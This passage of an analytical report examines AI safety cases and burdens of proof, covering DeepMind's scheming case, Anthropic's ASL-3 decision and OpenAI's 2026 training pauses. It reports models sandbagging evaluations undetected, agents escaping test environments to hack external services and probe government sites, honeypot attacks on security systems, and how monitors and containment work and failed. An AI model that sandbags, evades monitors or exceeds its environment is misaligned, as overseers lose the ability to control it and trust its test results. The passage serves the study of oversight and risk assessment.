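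Engineers who work with safety cases mostly distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute figures mean little and are more useful for comparing arguments. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a safety case against a required probability. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty doesn't go away when people stop putting numbers on it. They count it as a benefit of the method when the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system.

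Confidence estimates can justify rejecting a weak safety case, because an argument can't be more likely to hold than the weakest claim it needs. If a developer reports 99% confidence overall but 95% confidence in a necessary claim, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whichever method produced them. Approval is harder to justify this way, since overall confidence may be high only because nobody wrote down the most serious doubt.

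### Language models as the experts

Some of the numbers for individual claims come from tests, but others are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. One established way to get such forecasts is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini as the experts, gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst, and let them revise for up to five rounds.

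Barrett and colleagues first tried the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On their measure, its probabilities matched what happened better than those of the site's human forecasters. They then used it to estimate how likely each of eight possible weaknesses in the cyber safety case was to be real. The estimates were 62% to 73% for seven of them, including that evaluators might bias tests under pressure, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to defeat the extra training that testers use to bring out its abilities. The safety case was an unfinished template, and they expected that further work would deal with most of the weaknesses.

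Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, and the paper presents this consistency as an advantage over human judgment. It does help a regulator who wants to check how a developer got its number. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be. The procedure also gives extra weight to copies whose answers change least between rounds, which may favor copies that don't revise their answers when they should.

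Success on Metaculus doesn't show that the panel is reliable on safety-case questions either. The Metaculus questions had clear answers, whereas nobody may ever find out whether an evaluator biased a test. A decision-maker who relied on the panel would be trusting an AI adviser's judgment, which is a small deference argument, and would need some evidence that the adviser is reliable on questions of this kind. The panel seems most useful for spotting claims that deserve a closer look.

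### Looking for defeaters

A *defeater* is a doubt or fact that, if true, would undermine part of a safety case. It may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that good evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence that staff know how to switch a system off. Evidence that executives ignore the procedure under commercial pressure wouldn't change that, but it would weaken the drill's support for the claim that the company would switch the system off when needed.

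The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its defeaters. Barrett et al. recommend a search in three steps. The writers first attack their own argument, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Then colleagues who didn't work on the case look for defeaters, and after them outsiders do the same. Barrett et al. cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident.

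They compare this to a trial, where the biases of prosecution and defence are supposed to cancel out. The comparison is too optimistic when one side has all the documents, because an outside critic who sees only a published summary can't offset the bias of the developer who chose what went into it. Krywko's interviews with auditors suggest that access to staff matters at least as much as access to files.

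Under Assurance 2.0, a claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported until somebody has dealt with every defeater against that claim. Without exceptions, this rule would be stricter than the illustrative 90% standard for contained training given earlier, which leaves room for some doubt. But the method lets a decision-maker accept a minor remaining doubt after assessing the risk, though the developer can't simply ignore it.

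That assessment may be impossible for some AI risks. The cyber safety case relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack, since nobody can test for an attack nobody has thought of. If the monitoring is in doubt, someone has to estimate the harm from the attacks it would miss, which are the same unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could withstand surprises, but they don't show how.

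They also leave open how confident a reviewer should be after the developer answers a defeater. Confidence might return to its old level, or rise above it because the argument has survived a challenge. It can also end up lower, as in the example about Welsh, where it fell from 96% to 92%.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both "stealth" matching that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model lacked the necessary capabilities.

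Six people spent about a day a week for three months looking for flaws in this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests but conclude that the case falls well short of what a high-stakes decision requires.

The reviewers worked mostly from public documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers didn't know which staff would use the model, or what tools and supervision it would have. It wasn't clear whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" precisely, so the reviewers used their own threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind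 had used the case to make a decision or meant it as research.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. Several concern DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported this claim by comparing the model to an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company. The reviewers respond with two cases where severe harm occurred without anyone hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad code change.

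These examples are good evidence that ordinary oversight can fail, but they were accidents, and DeepMind's argument was mainly about deliberate scheming. Knight's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The examples most weaken the headline claim, because it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. DeepMind could have avoided some of this problem by stating a narrower claim.

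The reviewers' criticism of the tests is stronger. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one puzzle, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. The model was also tested mostly by itself, whereas a model in use has tools, stored memory and instructions that might give it much of the information it needs about its situation.

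DeepMind also gave no argument that the model hadn't *sandbagged*, or deliberately done badly on the tests. If scheming needs two abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so each set of tests backs up the other. But a model that sandbagged could fail both sets, and then the second adds little protection. The reviewers want DeepMind to show that both abilities are missing. That would make the argument more demanding, but sandbagging could still undermine both sets of tests.

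They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model can't do well on these particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. They gave no probabilities because the tests overlapped and the inputs would have been too subjective. As a hypothetical example of weak support, if the results were twice as likely from a model without the abilities as from one with them, a reviewer who was 80% confident that the model lacked them would become 89% confident. Moving from 80% to 99% would take results about 25 times as likely.

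The reviewers want developers to say what decision a safety case supports, exactly which system it covers and when it expires. Developers should also list the ways the system could cause harm, explain what they did about sandbagging, and say which parts of the argument they trust least. Outsiders should be able to run tests and read logs, under confidentiality if necessary, and the two sides should have several rounds of discussion. For claims about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, this would at least let outsiders check how hard the developer tried to bring out the capability.

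DeepMind deserves some leeway, because the reviewers held what may be a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision, and one of them, Bloomfield, co-created the method they used. Some of their complaints are that DeepMind didn't follow that method's conventions, which matters less than whether the model is safe. But the tests were narrow and DeepMind didn't address sandbagging, and both problems would trouble a reviewer using any method.

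### Writing a case to confirm a conclusion

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have more fundamental problems than a few weak tests. They object that these cases start too late in a system's life, and they argue that AI researchers justify the method by its record in other industries but leave out much of what those industries do. If so, that record is little evidence that the method will work for AI. In those industries, engineers develop a safety case throughout a system's life, as they list hazards, remove or reduce them, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document in which its authors approve what they had already decided.

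Some of their examples are stronger than others. They criticize the cyber safety case, the same template that Barrett and colleagues worked on, for citing evidence for a claim without the argument that should connect the two. This gap is real, and the DeepMind reviewers found it too. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions in training affect what happens after release. Separate decisions still need separate standards, but a safety case for release should include the doubts from training.

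Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a safety case alongside a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is less convincing than their other points. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three such counter-arguments and found them useful, and a reviewer who suspects paper safety has good reason to want someone to argue the other side.

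The worked example from Feakins and colleagues is more closely tied to the system's history than most, running from training data to monitoring after release. It is meant to show that developers have controlled hazards as thoroughly as possible. That goal doesn't set a required level of confidence that the controls work, and a developer could do everything possible and still fall short of 95% confidence.

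Treating a safety case as paperwork can leave fatal dangers undetected. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had led work on a safety case for the aircraft, which was supposed to find this kind of danger. The Nimrod Review, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

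BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The review found that the company still gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and didn't disclose how much remained. The customer and the independent adviser didn't check closely enough to find out.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of its safety, but the RAF had modified it during those years, including adding the equipment for refuelling in the air, so the early flights were not trials of the aircraft that burned. An AI developer is likewise mistaken to count a year of trouble-free use in favour of a model that it has since retrained or given new tools. The list of open hazards in the Nimrod safety case was better evidence of the state of the case than its conclusion was, and a reviewer would do well to ask for such a list first.

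## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Test results may not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Until they do, the company needs a presumption. It can treat the model as below the threshold until somebody shows that it is above, or as above until somebody rules that out.

### Comparing the costs of error

If the safety claim is "this model is below the threshold", the A/(A + R) rule gives how probable that claim must be before a company leaves the stronger safeguards off. A is the harm from leaving them off a model that needs them, and R is the harm from putting them on a model that doesn't. If missing safeguards are 19 times as bad as needless ones, the company should treat the model as above the threshold until it is 95% sure that the model is below.

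If a company treats every model as below the capability threshold until it is 95% sure that the model has crossed it, it will leave the safeguards off even when there is a 94% chance that the model needs them. That makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as missing ones, which is hard to believe when the safeguard is a filter on questions about nerve agents.

Needless safeguards do hinder legitimate work, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with strong restrictions on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that asked the model to write an exploit proving that a software flaw was real. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while the version for selected security organizations completed 92%. An honest security engineer outside those organizations therefore loses nearly all of this help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit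 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

R is much larger if crossing the threshold means stopping training or release. If A stays at 19 and R rises from 1 to 10, the required probability falls from 95% to about 66%. This may soon be a practical problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that one company could manage the safeguards for its current thresholds, but that the strictest ones it had planned might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". If a threshold requires safeguards that nobody can build, a company that can't rule out a crossing has to stop.

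A company can avoid part of this difficulty by deciding on each precaution separately instead of making them all depend on one finding. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of a crossing is above R/(A + R), where A and R are the losses for that precaution. If A is 19 and R is 1 for a filter, the filter is worth adding when the chance is above 5%. A six-month halt might have an A of 30 and an R of 20, which would make it worthwhile only when the chance is above 40%. For a model with a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, the company would add the filter but not halt.

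### What a negative result is worth

If 1,000 models each have a 30% chance of having crossed a capability threshold, about 300 will have crossed it. A test that catches 80% of crossings and clears 90% of models below the threshold would miss 60 of those 300 and clear 630 of the other 700. Of the 690 models with a negative result, 60, or 8.7%, would have crossed the threshold.

A second, independent test with the same accuracy would miss 12 of the remaining 60 models that had crossed the threshold and clear 567 of the 630 that had not. Of the 579 models cleared by both tests, 12 (2.1%) would have crossed the threshold.

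| Test results | Chance that the model has crossed | Treated as below until 95% sure it is above | Treated as above until 95% sure it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Below | Above |
| One negative | 8.7% | Below | Above |
| Two negatives | 2.1% | Below | Below |
| One positive, one negative | 43% | Below | Above |
| One positive | 77% | Below | Above |
| Two positives | 96% | Above | Above |

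The two presumptions agree only when both tests point the same way. Everywhere else, the presumption decides what happens to the model.

The 2.1% depends on the second test catching 80% of the models that the first one missed, which may be far too optimistic. If the first test failed to draw out a model's full ability because of poor prompts, too little time, or the model holding back on purpose, the second will probably fail too. Suppose half of the 60 missed models would pass any test of this kind, and the second test catches 80% of the other half. Then 36 crossings remain among 603 models, or 6%, and the company is still short of 95%. If the second test misses all 60, the figure is 9.6%, slightly worse than after one test, because false alarms have removed some harmless models from the group that passed.

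OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its system card for Astra, where it calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that further training, longer runs and different supporting software might bring out more capability. A developer with one negative result and another week for testing would probably learn more by trying these than by writing another set of questions.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

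Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard without having established that the model needed them. The relevant capability threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required the stricter protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these protections, but it could not yet conclude the same about Opus 4.

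It is harder to prove that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold than to prove that it is below it. The margin gives some protection against abilities that testers failed to draw out, although Anthropic didn't say how wide it had to be. The company described its decision as proactive and as erring on the side of caution, but under its own rule it had little choice unless it could show that the model was well short of the threshold.

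The protections included automatic filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related questions and answers, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure computers, which slows theft because the weights are very large files. Anthropic expected the filters to block some harmless questions, and it kept open the option of removing or adjusting the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also had to apply "above until ruled out" to the threshold for the next level of protections, and there it ruled out the need for them.

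This was a good decision given that the possible harm was mass death and Anthropic later reported that the safeguards were affordable. But the option to remove safeguards later is worth less if the evidence needed to justify removing them never arrives. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. In July 2026, Anthropic was still planning to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. A company that adopts a precaution "for now" should therefore estimate R over several years.

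### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cyberattack capability, above the High level that the company's earlier models had reached. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general instruction.

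On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI published no scores.

Even so, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also describes a two-week pause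 in some training. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

By 1 September, OpenAI had gone from saying "cannot rule out" to announcing, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI gave this result little weight because the model might have seen the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

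The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to give Astra any ideas. Astra broke into a browser within 29 hours, but the experts then realized that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

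OpenAI reported full successes against two hardened systems, which may not show that a model can attack "many" of them. Irregular, an outside security company, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This evidence could reasonably have left a reviewer less than 95% confident that Astra had crossed the threshold, but the browser result alone was enough to rule out 95% confidence that it hadn't.

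OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model, after settling the threshold question and judging its safeguards sufficient. Better evidence about new attacks on hardened targets came later, from a simulated company network on which the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can mount such attacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of the 12 tests before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". These results appeared almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so a company that had waited for them before adding safeguards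 would have had none during that time.

The framework made it easier for OpenAI to admit that the model had crossed the threshold, because a Critical model could still go on sale once its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement. If the label had meant an indefinite ban, the company would have had a strong motive to emphasize Irregular's results and the missing protections in the first browser test.

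### Both presumptions in one document

OpenAI's treatment of biology in the Astra system card is less consistent. For the High level, which covers helping novices produce known threats, the company ran four tests with "indicative" pass marks. Astra passed three, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might change this decision.

One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, below the pass mark of 80%. But it refused many of the questions, and it may have been able to answer some of those. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This applies "above until ruled out" to individual questions, and it makes sense because a user who gets past the refusals would also get the knowledge.

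OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical, the level that covers help for experts in creating new threats, because it missed the pass mark on all four tests for that level, three of them new. It missed by fairly wide margins. For example, it scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. But OpenAI called three of the four pass marks difficult to set, and chose them using its own discussions and a survey of 14 experts. All four tests are about prediction, while the Critical level also covers creative ideas and carrying out a whole project.

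The tests could also share a flaw. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations, it did so without being detected. It may not have done so here, and OpenAI also used versions of the model trained not to refuse, but four negative results from a model that can hide its ability are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. OpenAI treated the absence of a positive result in biology as enough to rule out a crossing, whereas it had acted in cybersecurity because it could not rule one out, even though the possible harm at the biology level is at least as great.

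A negative finding also goes out of date quickly. In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Eleven weeks later, it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for admitting this. He thinks the new models are probably below the Critical level for biology, but he isn't confident. Under the rule OpenAI used for cyberattacks in August, that much doubt would have triggered the stronger safeguards.

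### What counts as a "strong argument"

The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026), recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for certain claims for each of four thresholds. Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not.

| Threshold | Claims that need a strong argument |
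|---|---|
| The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Attackers, including well-funded ones, won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
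| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their work | The systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
| The model can replace the company's researchers, or AI research has sped up dramatically | Not even state-backed users or company insiders will get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the models themselves are unlikely to cause one |

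The claims get harder to prove further down the table. Safeguards for known weapons have to stop small teams, while those for new weapons have to hold against well-resourced groups. Anthropic calls this a "higher standard", but it raises only what the safeguards must do. The required confidence that they work is still only "strong". If a mistake does more harm at the later thresholds, the required probability that the safeguards work should rise as well.

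Anthropic explicitly raises the standard of proof only at the last threshold. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be good at deceiving people. Anthropic therefore wants analyses of threats from AI systems to meet "very high evidentiary standards" and to consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. It doesn't explicitly set this higher standard for the arguments about users and insiders.

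This could be demanding. Suppose a reviewer is initially 50% sure that a model is safe, and thinks an unsafe model would have a 5% chance of doctoring the evidence undetected. By the same calculation as for the broken test equipment in the last section, the chance that the model is unsafe is still at least 4.8%, however good the results look.

"Very high" could mean either 95% or 99.9%. If it means 95%, the results in the example would already be good enough. If it means 99.9%, the chance of successful doctoring has to be about 1 in 1,000 or less, and the developer would need evidence that the model had no opportunity to tamper with, such as tests that people designed, ran and marked on separate computers.

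The claims are as imprecise as the standard. One reviewer might take "significantly more likely" to mean that the risk doubles, and another that it rises by 10%. Courts don't put numbers on their standards of proof either, but judges have applied those standards to thousands of cases, and higher courts correct their mistakes. "Strong argument" has no such history. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the analysis is adequate. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to judge the arguments eventually.

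In the table, the presumption also depends on how each threshold is worded. The sabotage threshold is met if AI systems could "plausibly" carry out sabotage, so a developer has to make the argument unless it can dismiss the possibility. The research threshold is met if Anthropic "determine[s]" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Automation need only be a plausible cause, but somebody still has to establish the doubling. The definition has no rule for cases where the company can't tell whether the threshold has been met, which the "sufficiently far below" rule covered in 2025. Evidence is most likely to be corrupt at the research threshold, and a finding that a model has crossed it can also trigger compulsory outside review of Anthropic's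 Risk Reports.

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the burden of proof matters more than the exact probability required. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In the earlier example, a model with one positive and one negative result is 57% likely to be below the threshold. That meets neither a 60% nor a 99% standard, so the decision depends on whether someone has to prove that the model is below the threshold or that it is above. When Anthropic was unsure about its own models, it added the safeguards. The same uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, because they were waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

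Anthropic says that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair reason to leave the tests open, but the company could still commit to treating a model as having crossed the threshold unless it is, say, 95% sure that the model hasn't. It can set that number before choosing the tests, because the number depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be.

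## Starting and continuing a training run

A company can't test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until the model exists. When deciding whether to start a training run, it has a plan, computers and the results of earlier or smaller runs.

The danger depends on the kind of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text and does little else. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Those tasks can involve running code or searching for information, so the model is already taking actions during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 were therefore mostly about RL.

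### What a developer can show before the start

A safety case for a training run needs to show that the training environment can contain a model up to some level of ability, and that the model won't exceed that level before the next check. The developer can test the environment before the run by attacking it to see what breaks, but can only forecast the model's future ability.

| Claim | When the developer can support it | Main evidence |
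|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Largely before the start | Attacks on the environment by people and earlier models |
| Staff can stop the run quickly | Before the start | Unannounced drills |
| Monitors notice forbidden actions | Partly before the start | Planted examples, then real alerts |
| The model's abilities stay within what the environment can hold | Only up to the next review | Forecasts from smaller runs, then tests |
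| Training isn't teaching the model to cheat or deceive | Only as training proceeds | Tests of behaviour, and checks on what earned high scores |

Even the claim about the internet is partly a forecast. The best automated attacker available before the run is an older model, and the run is meant to produce a better one. The new model may escape an environment that contained the old one, so the developer should repeat the attacks during the run, using the latest version of the model as the attacker.

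Smaller training runs are a fairly good guide to how well a larger model will predict text, but a worse guide to its particular abilities. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. If a dangerous ability emerged that fast, and the developer's reviews were widely spaced, it could develop fully between one review and the next.

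The developer can decide how far apart to space reviews from what it knows about the environment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has good evidence the environment can contain any model scoring up to 60 on a hacking test, and that the model scored 40 at the last review. In smaller runs, each doubling of computing power usually added 5 points, but one added 15. If the run stops for review after every doubling, a repeat of the worst jump would take the model to 55, which the environment can contain. If it stops after every second doubling, two such jumps would take the model to 70, and the developer has no evidence that the environment can contain a model scoring that high. Once the model reaches 50, a single jump of 15 would take it past 60, so the developer has to review before the next doubling is complete or strengthen the environment first.

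OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Testing at each doubling is sensible for pre-training, but in RL a model's behaviour can change without much extra compute, so reviews also need other triggers, such as a jump in test scores or a serious alert.

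MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of warning signs drawn up in advance will be incomplete, perhaps fatally. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about extinction from AI, would instead have developers estimate the total risk and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. But estimating the total risk also requires imagining some of the ways things might go wrong, so the estimate would have the same gaps. MIRI's objection is a better argument for requiring a safety margin at each review than for abandoning the lists.

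### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had run the models without its usual safeguards because it expected the test environment to contain them, and it wasn't monitoring them. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had thus left out a safeguard that might have caught the environment's failure because it misjudged the model's ability.

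OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. Its two-week training pause covered RL on the latest models meant for deployment. In August, after its finding about Astra, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run. It first wanted smaller-scale training and tests to provide "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight.

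A company needs less doubt about a run's safety to justify postponing it than to justify cancelling it. Suppose a few weeks' delay does 1 unit of harm, starting an unsafe run does 50, and smaller runs during the delay would reveal half of all unsafe cases. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the run is unsafe is above 4%, because at 4% the expected harm avoided (0.04 × 0.5 × 50) equals the 1 unit of harm from the delay. A company could therefore be 95% sure that a run was safe and still be right to wait. This reason for waiting no longer applies if the smaller runs are unlikely to change the company's decision.

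For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most urgent alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show "conclusively" that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

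OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% of inference, the computing a model does to produce output, though the share varies widely between jobs. The estimate leaves out the computing used to update the model, so Constantin's description of monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. Still, this is one of the few published figures for the computing a safeguard uses during training, and anyone estimating what stricter standards would require can use it.

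The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It also reported a "honeypot" test, which gave models a very hard task and a tempting chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

That improvement is much too large to be luck unless there were very few tests. But a model that had become better at recognizing honeypots would also have avoided them. OpenAI didn't say what result would have been good enough to restart the run, or whether this test was decisive. Since it had promised to wait for more evidence of alignment, it should have explained how much evidence it needed and why it now had enough.

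Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company doesn't have to stop because a competitor's model misbehaved. But Axios also noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents, so Anthropic's statement needed evidence as much as OpenAI's restart did.

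### A second pause in September

On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks in a supposedly isolated environment reached a public chatbot on the internet. It got out through the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, which OpenAI hadn't filtered thoroughly enough. An alert went off within 15 minutes and people began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but ending the run took 2.5 hours, according to 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. This was a big improvement on July, when there was no monitoring. But if this was one of the most urgent alerts, the staff took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed.

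On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to resume, but "confident" could mean almost any probability.

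During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its training environment. It had left a few connections open for logging, measuring performance and checking identities. The agents found flaws in nearly all of these services that gave them a limited route to the internet. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, says OpenAI then patched the software, tightened the network and told the suppliers. In August, OpenAI had said its new controls were designed so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to let a model out. The attacks showed why a developer should test such a claim before restarting a run.

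By 23 October, OpenAI had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It now trains frontier models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until its safeguards are good enough to lower the risk of unauthorized actions online. It cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was relying on a control argument because it couldn't yet make a good enough trustworthiness argument for a model in training.

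This was a better basis for resuming than the one OpenAI gave in August. Engineers can more easily check whether a model has a route to the internet than whether it would behave well with one. They still have to repeat the attacks after every patch, because a patch can open a new route.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to decide, which may have been most of the delay in September. The automatic stop removes that delay when monitoring detects the internet access.

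### The September guidelines

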